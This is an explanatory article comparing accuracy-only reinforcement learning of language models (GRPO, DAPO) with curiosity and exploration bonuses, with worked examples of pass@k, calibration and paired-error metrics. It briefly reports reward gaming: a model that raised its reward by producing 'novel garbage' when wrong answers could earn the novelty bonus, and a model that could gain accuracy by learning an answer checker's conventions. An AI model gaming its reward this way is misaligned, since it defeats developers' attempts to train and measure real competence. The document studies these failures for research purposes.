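# Training AI on Accuracy Alone or with Added Curiosity and Exploration Rewards: How the Errors Differ

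## What accuracy and exploration objectives reward

In reinforcement learning, developers choose a rule that gives each of an AI system's outputs a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Under an accuracy objective, the reward depends only on whether the output is correct or the system completes the task. An exploration bonus is an extra reward for outputs, actions or situations that are new or uncertain to the learner. A curiosity reward is an exploration bonus based on the learner's own surprise, uncertainty or learning progress.

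The choice of training objective can matter even when average accuracy stays the same. Two systems might each answer half of all questions correctly on a single try. A consistent system gets the same half right every time and never solves the rest, while an erratic system has an even chance on every question. With ten tries per question, the erratic system solves nearly all of them at least once, while the consistent one still solves only half. The systems may also differ in the confidence they assign to wrong answers. A system's error profile covers which cases it fails, how often, how confidently and with what result.

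Most of the recent evidence comes from large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The policy is the trained system seen as a probability distribution over outputs. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that adding a token to a text involves no chance, so all the randomness in a rollout comes from the policy. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. Some base models have already learned from the outputs of other models that went through reinforcement learning.

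### Training on accuracy, step by step

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and the model receives a reward for correct ones. The program compares final answers in mathematics with known solutions and runs tests on code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known example. Its first model, R1-Zero, received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format, but no reward for the content of the reasoning.

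The algorithm behind it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice trained a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how well an answer would score. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same problem:

1. Sample a group of answers to one problem from the current policy. DeepSeek-R1 used 16 per question, and eight is also common.
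2. Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. This gives the answer's advantage.
5. Make every token in answers with a positive advantage likelier, and every token in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

In the last step, GRPO limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

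Take a group of eight answers of which two are correct. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. For right-or-wrong scores, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G, where k of G answers are correct. Here that is √12/8, or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Bay and Yearick also prove that the standard deviation sets the strength of the whole update: it multiplies the contrast between the correct and the incorrect answers. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

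| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Strength of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none present | 0 |

A lone success gets the largest push of any correct answer, so GRPO already favours rare successes once they turn up. The division in step 4 contributes a lot to this effect, but researchers disagree about whether to use it. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out, which cuts the strength of a group with one correct answer in eight from 66% to 44% of an evenly split group's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the division biases training towards questions on which the answers hardly vary, but that without it, questions with only a few correct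 answers count for less, even though they may carry valuable signal.

The top and bottom rows are the important ones for exploration. If all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also zero, and *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) Such groups are common. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get all eight answers wrong about 66% of the time, and a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts will do so 99% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the calculation to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be either all correct or all wrong.

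*DAPO* (2025), a widely used refinement of GRPO, trains only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and keeps sampling problems until it has enough such groups. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), including groups whose answers are all right or all wrong shrinks the overall update and makes it noisier. Filtering out these groups prevents this, but it doesn't help the model learn from problems it never solves, which drop out of training.

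Even in a group with both correct and wrong answers, an accuracy objective doesn't reward or penalize variety or confidence. In the group with two successes, both correct answers get +1.73, whether they use the same textbook method or two different ones. All six wrong answers get −0.58, whether they admit doubt or claim certainty. Variety and confidence can still change a great deal during training, but as side effects.

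### Adding a bonus to the reward

The usual alternative keeps the task reward and adds a second term:

**total reward = task reward + weight × bonus**

The bonus may measure rarity (how seldom the learner has met similar cases), surprise (how far an outcome departs from the learner's prediction), disagreement (how much several models differ about the case) or learning progress (how fast the learner's predictions are improving). Its weight determines how much it counts relative to correctness. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) uses a weight of 0.5 in its main experiments, with a correctness score of +1 or −1. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rescales a diversity bonus and a usefulness bonus to a standard spread and adds them with a weight of 0.1. These weights cannot be compared directly because they multiply bonuses on different scales.

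Suppose one answer in the group of eight takes an unusual approach and earns a bonus of 1, the rest earn none, and the bonus has a weight of 0.5. If the unusual answer is one of the two correct ones, its advantage rises from 1.73 to 2.14, while that of the conventional correct answer falls to 1.24. Training then reinforces the less familiar of two correct methods more strongly. If the unusual answer is wrong, it still receives 0.5, which is above the group's new mean of about 0.31. Its advantage is +0.44, so GRPO makes a wrong answer more likely.

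Punjwani and Goldblum close this gap by giving the bonus only to correct answers. When they gave it to all answers, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward by producing "novel garbage". If every answer in a group is wrong and all of them are eligible for the bonus, only the bonus differs between answers, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. A weight of 0.005 then yields the same advantages as a weight of 0.5, apart from the effect of the small constant added to the standard deviation. So on problems where the model fails completely, plain GRPO with such a bonus would train on novelty alone, at full strength. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoids this, but leaves all-wrong groups as uninformative as before.

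### Random sampling, rewarded novelty and chosen data

Researchers use the word "exploration" for several mechanisms, which Yang and colleagues' survey treats separately. Three of them are easy to confuse.

A language model's outputs vary even without an exploration bonus, because it samples tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its choices. If it gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, then temperature 2 makes them 75% and 25%, and temperature 0.5 makes them about 99% and 1%. Changing the temperature doesn't change the reward. A model trained on accuracy alone therefore also explores, in the sense that its attempts differ, and it can find a better method by chance, but it gets no reward for the variation itself.

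A reward for novelty changes the objective itself, so that training favours new outputs over equally successful familiar ones. The entropy bonus is a borderline case because it rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out, which preserves random variation, but does not depend on whether any particular output is new.

Data selection affects which examples the learner sees. A training curriculum may move from easy problems to hard ones, and in active learning the learner picks the cases that people will label. Either can be combined with a reward for accuracy alone. DAPO's filter on unanimous groups is also a form of data selection, because it selects problems without rewarding novelty.

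*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) defines curiosity even more strictly. A curious system must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions as it goes, choose actions for what they will teach it, and keep what it has learned. In the paper's example of an agent studying a new material, an agent that explores by chance generates varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order, while a curious agent works out what each competing hypothesis predicts for the available experiments and runs the experiment that best tells the hypotheses apart.

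Many "curiosity" bonuses for language models fail this standard because they measure how improbable the model finds its own text, not anything about the world. The criticism seems fair, though the field also uses the term more loosely and still calls such a bonus a curiosity reward because it derives from the learner's own uncertainty. Earning the bonus, however, doesn't prove that the learner has found anything out.

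### Uncertainty that more data would remove

A learner that seeks out uncertain cases should seek ones it can learn from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the standard distinction by comparing a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may put both at fifty-fifty, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while nothing could tell them in advance how the coin will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can in principle be reduced with more information, whereas aleatoric uncertainty, or irreducible noise, comes from chance in the process itself.

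An exploration bonus can fail if it treats randomness as something to learn. A learner rewarded for surprise can fixate on a source of pure randomness, because its prediction errors there never shrink. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a screen of static. Amayuelas and colleagues describe how researchers responded by rewarding learning progress, the rate at which prediction error falls. A learner makes no progress on static, so it stops earning reward for watching it.

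The boundary between noise and ignorance is less firm than the coin example suggests. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that some apparent noise disappears once the learner measures more about each case. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a case where more data doesn't reduce ignorance. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while every label in another region equals a single hidden bit. The learner's uncertainty about that bit is ignorance by any sensible standard, but no number of examples from the training region reduces it, while one example from the other region would remove it.

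The case is artificial, but a milder version is plausible. If a small share of the training data comes from the neglected region, the uncertainty falls, but slowly. When that share is one example in ten thousand, the learner needs on the order of ten thousand examples before it makes much progress. A language model in RLVR is in a similar position because it generates its own training data. If its policy gives a successful approach a tiny probability, further rollouts mostly repeat the approaches it already favors.

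### What the disagreement is about

There are three competing views on what developers should reward. The first is that accuracy is enough. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 hypothesised that, with a reliable checker and few constraints on how the model reasons, training would bring out new strategies by itself. The second is that developers must reward exploration because, as Punjwani and Goldblum put it, RLVR "can only reinforce what the model samples". The third is that developers should instead reward honest confidence, so that a model signals its doubt when it cannot avoid an error.

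Average accuracy cannot show which of these views is right, so researchers use other measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Coverage is the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, for example, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed 640 attempts at each of 60 competition problems and treated those that remained unsolved as a practical mark of the model's limits. They acknowledge that pass@k also counts correct final answers reached through invalid reasoning.

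A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A well-calibrated model can still have poor coverage. The consistent and the erratic system would both be calibrated if they attached 50% confidence to every answer, but the consistent system would still get the same half of the questions wrong every time.

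## How researchers compare two error profiles

Consider two models and 100 problems. Model A always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30, and it states a confidence of 0.95 on every answer. Model B always solves 50, stating 1.0, and solves each of the other 50 with probability 0.4, stating 0.4. B averages 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 70 correct answers, so both models have a pass@1 of 70%. Other measures separate them:

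| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 70% | 70% |
| Pass@5 | 70% | 96% |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Error rate on the most confident half of answers | 30% | 0% |

Model B does better on every row except the first, but it isn't better for every purpose. A solves 70 problems on every attempt, while B solves only 50. B solves more problems at least once, which helps only if something, such as a program that runs tests, can pick out the correct attempt.

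### Counting solved problems over many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), which treats coverage as the main measure of a model's reasoning capacity, defines pass@k by this formula. For each of B's uncertain problems, the chance of success within five attempts is 1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92, so B should solve about 50 + 46 = 96 problems. The formula has to be applied to each problem separately, because putting the average accuracy of 70% into it would wrongly give 99.8% for both models.

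Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators draw n samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. With ten samples of which two are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is about 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 0.67, and this shortcut comes out too low on average.

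The estimate is steadier when the number of samples, n, is well above k. When n equals k, each problem scores either 1 or 0. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) draw 1,024 samples per problem in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* and report overall averages only up to k = 256. Even 256 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

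At large k, pass@k is a poor measure of reliability. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose a companion measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Model A's Cover@τ is 70% at every threshold above zero. Model B's is 100% up to τ = 0.4 and 50% above that. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) at threshold τ. At k = 1 every threshold counts equally, so the area under the curve is ordinary accuracy (for B, 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%). At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%.

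Trained models can also have nearly equal accuracy but different error profiles. Dragoi and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with GRPO and one with GSPO, a variant that weights its updates by whole answers instead of single tokens. On unfamiliar versions of five mathematics tasks, accuracy was 17.9% for GRPO and 18.0% for GSPO. GRPO solved 22.7% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, compared with 20.3% for GSPO, but GSPO solved 15.4% at least four-fifths of the time, compared with 12.0% for GRPO.

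*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a hybrid system that generates text with the base model but takes some tokens from the RL-trained one. The hybrid's accuracy on competition problems was 27.2%, close to the RL-trained model's 28.3%, but in 256 attempts it solved more problems than either model alone.

### Scoring stated confidence

Researchers commonly use four measures of confidence, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports all of them. Each measure is computed from n answers. Each answer has a stated confidence q between 0 and 1 and an outcome a, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

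Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and compares confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

**ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / n) × |share correct in bin − mean confidence in bin|**

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where the gap is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. B has no gap in either of its bins. ECE doesn't measure whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If A stated 0.70 every time, its ECE would drop to zero, but its confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers.

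The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome:

**Brier = (1/n) × sum of (q − a)²**

The Brier score for A is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27, nearly all of it from the 30 confident errors. For B it is 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.12. Stating 0.70 throughout would only bring A down to 0.21, because giving every answer the same confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right, which is why some developers build the score into the training reward. The drawback is that the score mixes accuracy with self-knowledge, so a model can improve it just by getting more answers right.

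AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Every comparison for A is a tie, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance. For B, 50 of the 70 correct answers rank above every wrong answer and the other 20 tie with them, which gives 50/70 + ½ × 20/70 ≈ 0.86. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels. If B's levels were 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 1.0 and 0.4, its AUROC would be the same, although it would assign 0.98 confidence to answers that are wrong 60% of the time.

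The last measure plots the error rate against the share of questions answered, as the model answers in decreasing order of confidence. (Much of the literature calls this share "coverage", which here means something else.) B makes no errors on the half of the questions it is most confident about, and its error rate reaches 30% when it answers everything. A has the same confidence in every answer, so no threshold can improve on its 30%. Averaging the error rate over all shares gives the area under this curve, which is 0.30 for A and 0.075 for B, assuming B's error rate rises in a straight line between its two points. Of the four measures, this is the closest to what matters in use, but it also depends on overall accuracy.

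The measures can lead to different conclusions about real models. Fan and colleagues compared GRPO with RLCR, a method that adds a Brier term to the reward. When they trained on mathematics and tested on code, the two methods had similar accuracy (49.5% for GRPO and 50.2% for RLCR), but RLCR was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.228 against 0.315. When they both trained and tested on code, RLCR again had a much lower ECE (0.075 against 0.182), but the areas under the error curves were almost identical, at 21.4% and 21.5%, because RLCR ranked its answers better but got fewer of them right.

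### Comparing the same problems one by one

None of these scores shows which problems each model fails. For that, researchers give both models the same problems and put each problem into one cell of a two-by-two table: solved by both, by only one of the two, or by neither. Suppose A's 70 problems include the 50 that B always solves. The expected counts, with the four cells listed as rows, are:

| Outcome | One attempt each | Five attempts each |
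|---|---|---|
| Both solve it | 58 | 68 |
| Only A solves it | 12 | 2 |
| Only B solves it | 12 | 28 |
| Neither solves it | 18 | 2 |

McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such a table, uses only the two middle rows. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either model. A split of 12 to 12 is consistent with that, but a split as uneven as 2 to 28 would occur less than once in a million times.

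The one-attempt column can't show whether A and B have different error profiles. If B were run twice, the expected table comparing the two runs would also be 58, 12, 12 and 18, so the 24 disagreements between A and B could come from random sampling alone. Making many attempts per problem resolves this, as does rerunning the same model for comparison. With five attempts, two runs of B would disagree on about 7 problems, compared with 30 for A and B.

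When the comparison is between a trained model and its base model, researchers can also break the table down by how often the base model solved each problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, uses four groups:

- Easy problems, which the base model solves in more than 60% of attempts.
- Reachable problems, which it solves in 10% to 60% of attempts.
- Boundary problems, with a success rate below 10% but a better than 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. In practice this means a success rate between about 0.2% and 10%.
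- Out-of-reach problems, which are the rest.

This breakdown can show where a model lost coverage when the total score hides the loss. Zhou sorts the problems using one set of base-model samples and scores the base model on another. This precaution is important because the base model's results vary between runs. If it solves certain problems once in 250 attempts on average, it will solve about 64% of them at least once in 256 attempts. If those same attempts decided which problems counted as "solved by the base model", a second run of the base model would appear to lose about 36% of them.

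### What a fair comparison requires

To attribute a difference in errors to the training objective, researchers have to keep everything else the same. In Zhou's main comparison, both methods used the same starting model, training problems, answer checker, number of rollouts, optimiser schedule, rule for picking the final checkpoint and sampling settings. Researchers also have to match total compute, because some exploration bonuses need an extra network or extra model calls, and the accuracy-only run could have used that compute for more rollouts.

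The apparent effect of an exploration bonus depends on when the baseline run is stopped. Zhou's GRPO run had a pass@1 of 25.0% at both step 300 and step 1,000, but its pass@256 fell from 70.2% to 68.4% between them. A separate run with an entropy bonus ended with a pass@256 of 70.8% and a pass@1 of 22.9%. Compared with the fully trained GRPO run, the bonus appears to raise pass@256 by 2.4 points. Compared with the step-300 checkpoint, the gain is only 0.6 points, and pass@1 is about two points lower. These are single runs, so the exact gaps mean little, but comparing only final checkpoints could make a bonus that just slows training look like one that finds new solutions.

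Identical test settings can favor one model over the other. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base and trained models the same prompt and sampling temperature. They included no worked examples, although base models often produce badly formatted text without them. Training usually makes a model's outputs less varied at a given temperature, so they also raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. This narrowed the gap in pass@k only slightly.

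The answer checker raises a similar problem. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) uses one checker for all methods that accepts only an exact text match after some tidying, so "0.5" fails where the answer key has "1/2". A model trained against such a checker can gain accuracy by learning its conventions. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests for this by having another language model label each wrong answer as a format error or a reasoning error, and the format errors are then checked by hand. Format errors were rare, and the gains from training came from better reasoning.

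Training runs also differ by chance, so researchers repeat them with several random seeds. Zhou's three GRPO runs averaged 68.3% at pass@256, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. With only three runs, the 95% interval is about ±1.7 points, wide enough to include the base model's 69.1%. Calibration can vary much more than accuracy, so a calibration result from a single run is weak evidence. For GRPO on code, Fan and colleagues report that accuracy varied by ±0.007 across seeds, while ECE varied by ±0.070 around a mean of 0.182.

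Small test sets add more noise. AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, has 30 problems a year across two exams. In *Where and What to Reward?*, the ranking of models with 32 attempts per problem changed from one year's exams to the next. The base model beat two of the RL-trained models on the 2026 problems, but only by two and three problems (11 against 9 and 8).

Tuning the weight of an exploration bonus can also bias the comparison. Takashiro and colleagues note that such bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward. If developers tune the weight on the test problems, or try ten weights for the bonus but only one configuration of the baseline, the result they pick will partly reflect luck. With run-to-run variation like that in Zhou's GRPO runs, the best of ten equally good settings would beat the average of the ten by about 1.1 points. Researchers can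 avoid this bias by choosing settings on separate validation problems and giving the accuracy-only baseline the same number of tries. Dragoi and colleagues, for instance, picked each method's checkpoint on familiar problems before testing on unfamiliar ones.

Finally, the evaluation shouldn't rely on the same quantity that the training rewarded. An entropy bonus directly raises token entropy, the unpredictability of each next token, so a rise in token entropy proves little. The model may be varying its wording while still giving the same answer. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares token entropy with answer entropy, which measures how widely the final answers vary over repeated attempts. In five RL-trained models, answer entropy fell on every benchmark, while token entropy rose in two and fell in the other three.

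If the reward depends on the confidence number a model writes down, evaluators also need a second measure of confidence, such as how often repeated attempts agree. Fan and colleagues calculated theirs from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible digit, instead of from the digit it wrote. On mathematics, this raised GRPO's AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 with no further training, so part of the apparent weakness came from the written numbers, which cluster on a few values. But this second measure still comes from the same place in the output, so agreement between attempts would be a more independent check.

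### Correct answers reached by luck

The main objection to pass@k is that it rewards guessing when k is large. One test set used by Dragoi and colleagues has only 30 different correct answers, and their starting model solved every problem in it when allowed 8,192 attempts at each. A program guessing at random among those 30 answers would solve 89% of the problems with 64 attempts per problem.

When a model gets many attempts per question, guessing inflates its score more on multiple-choice tests than on tests with many possible answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a base model scored 36.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Its score rose to 91% with 16 attempts and 100% with 1,024. Random guessing would score 99% with 16 attempts, higher than the model. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which makes guessing harder, but 1,024 random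 guesses would still include the correct answer 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose checking the reasoning as well as the answer. Their measure is CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the same estimator as pass@k but replaces c with the number of samples in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct. A smaller language model judged each chain several times, and the paper reports separate results for counting a chain as correct when at least one verdict was favourable, when a majority were, and when all were.

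One study compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by the DAPO recipe. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, where the base model solved most problems within a few tries, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions and free-form answers. Late in the researchers' own training run, the model got most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, but a substantial share of its responses still contained faulty reasoning.

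The remedy depends on the judge's accuracy, and a large k magnifies the judge's mistakes too. If a base model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning in 50 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of such chains, there is a 64% chance that it accepts at least one, which would make the base model look better than it is. Rejecting valid but untidy reasoning would make the base model look worse than it is, since base models write less tidily. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes.

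Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning. They took the grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, where lucky guesses should be most common. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME problems the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case for the base model. These samples are small, but they are evidence that the base model's rare successes were not mostly luck. Code offers a stronger check because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guesswork. In code, as in mathematics, the base model overtook the trained one as k, the number of attempts per problem, grew.

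The objection is therefore strongest on tests with few possible answers and weakest on code. Applying a reliability threshold such as Cover@τ is a safeguard that takes less work than judging every chain. Any threshold above 1 in 30 would rule out pure guessing on Dragoi and colleagues' 30-answer set. But it would also discard problems that a model solves by sound reasoning once in a hundred attempts, and developers hope to preserve those rare successes with exploration bonuses.

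## The case for training on accuracy alone

Training on accuracy alone can encourage exploration without rewarding it directly. If looking something up makes a correct answer more likely, a system earns more reward by doing so. People who favour accuracy-only training conclude that an exploration bonus adds little when exploration helps and does harm otherwise. They can also cite a mathematical result and two recent experiments in which training without a novelty bonus increased the number of problems a model could solve.

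### When a search is worth its cost

Suppose a system must choose between answers A and B, and it gives A a 70% chance of being right. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Before answering, the system can run a search that lowers its score by 0.05 and points to the right answer 90% of the time.

Without the search, the system answers A and expects to score 0.70. With the search, there are two possible results:

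- The search points to A in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of cases. A is then right with probability 0.63/0.66 ≈ 95%.
- The search points to B in the other 34%. B is then right with probability 0.27/0.34 ≈ 79%, so the system switches to B.

The system's expected accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.90. Decision theorists call this gain of 0.20 the value of information. Subtracting 0.05 for the search leaves a net gain of 0.15.

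If the search were right only 65% of the time, a result pointing to B would raise the probability of B from 30% to just 44%, so the system would answer A whatever the search returned. The information would have no value because it couldn't change the answer. The 90% search is equally useless to a system that is already 95% sure of A, since A would still be the better choice after a result in favour of B.

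A novelty bonus applies regardless of this distinction. If every unfamiliar search earns an extra 0.10, even the 65% search earns a net reward of 0.05 after the search penalty, although it produces no additional correct answers.

Training can teach a system the useful habit of searching without the system ever doing the calculation. RLVR scores whole rollouts, so when a search leads to a correct answer, training makes both the search and the answer more likely. Suppose half the rollouts on such questions run the 90% search and the other half answer A immediately. Before subtracting anything for the search, the two groups average 0.90 and 0.70, so the searching rollouts score 0.10 above the overall mean and training favours them. This works only if some rollouts already search.

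Gathering information sometimes improves only later answers. Suppose a test lowers the reward for the current answer by 0.30 but raises the reward for each of the next ten by 0.05, or 0.50 in total. The test is worth running, but a system rewarded for each answer separately would skip it. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed three conditions under which an agent trained only on task reward will learn to explore: the same task recurs, the agent remembers earlier attempts, and training credits early actions with later rewards.

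In one experiment, a small language model was trained to choose among three slot machines with unknown payout rates. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the rates scores 1, the model scored 0.70 when the rates stayed the same for an average of 30 rounds. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method that picks each machine with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, scored 0.61. The model did about as well as random choice when the rates changed after every round (0.04) or when its memory held only 32 tokens (−0.05). Removing credit for later rewards made no appreciable difference on the slot machines, but it lowered the score in a grid maze from 0.67 to 0.41.

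The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent on records of random actions, so it did not have to explore to collect its training data. The agent then learned from task reward how to explore new machines of the same kind.

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) identifies a harder case, in which an agent must give up reward early to get more later. Existing methods that maximised total reward got stuck on not exploring at all, even though exploring would have earned more reward overall. Training can therefore fail to produce exploration even when the objective favours it.

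### Why rare correct answers should become common

Sampling gives a language model some exploration without an added reward. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 8% of the time, and ten such groups contain at least one success 55% of the time. GRPO then reinforces a correct answer most strongly when it is the only one in its group.

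In theory, this kind of reinforcement should preserve every correct answer that the base model can produce. The argument applies to training that maximises

**expected reward − β × drift from the base model**

where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the ideal solution. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), leaves the wrong answers alone, and rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the base model succeeds with probability p, the new success rate is

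**p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)**

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000. A success rate of 0.1% becomes 95.7%, and one in a million becomes 2.2%, but a rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

The solution also keeps correct answers in their original proportions. In Dymetman's example, a base model has five possible outputs. Three are correct, with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two are wrong, with 25% each. As β shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy approaches 20%, 44% and 36% for the correct outputs, double their original probabilities, and zero for the wrong ones. Under these conditions pass@k can't fall at any k, so there would be no loss for a diversity bonus to correct.

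This result depends on the drift penalty. Without it, a policy that always gives the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that keeps all three. Some recent training recipes drop the penalty, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Mroueh (2025) proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that repeated rounds of GRPO with a drift penalty bring a model's success probability to a stable level above the reference model's.

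Dymetman's formula assumes that each update accounts for every possible output in proportion to its probability. Real updates use a handful of rollouts, and Zhou argues that a rare correct approach can fade before any rollout contains it. The formula also assumes that the model can represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman shows that if it can't, a weak penalty may favour a much narrower policy. In his example, a policy that is right 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the time eventually beats a policy that is right 93% of the time and keeps the original proportions.

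Even with these caveats, one can reasonably defend training on accuracy alone. If training loses correct answers because it samples too few rollouts, developers could sample more rollouts or choose them better without changing the reward.

### Search agents trained only on correct answers

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether task reward alone can increase the number of problems a model solves. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and trained it with GRPO on 200 questions, with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They measured PASS@(k,T), which is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of searching. T matters because some questions require searches that build on earlier ones. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first find out who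 directed the film.

Zhai and colleagues tested 100 of these two-step questions, which they call bridge questions, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. They also trained one model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training questions and another with an exploration bonus.

| Training | Solved at least once | Gained over the base model | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
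| None (base model) | 77 | – | – |
| Task reward only | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Task reward plus bonus, stopped early | 78 | 4 | 3 |
| Imitation of expert solutions | 73 | 3 | 7 |

Task reward made the model slightly worse on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better over many attempts. Yue and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics, where the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew.

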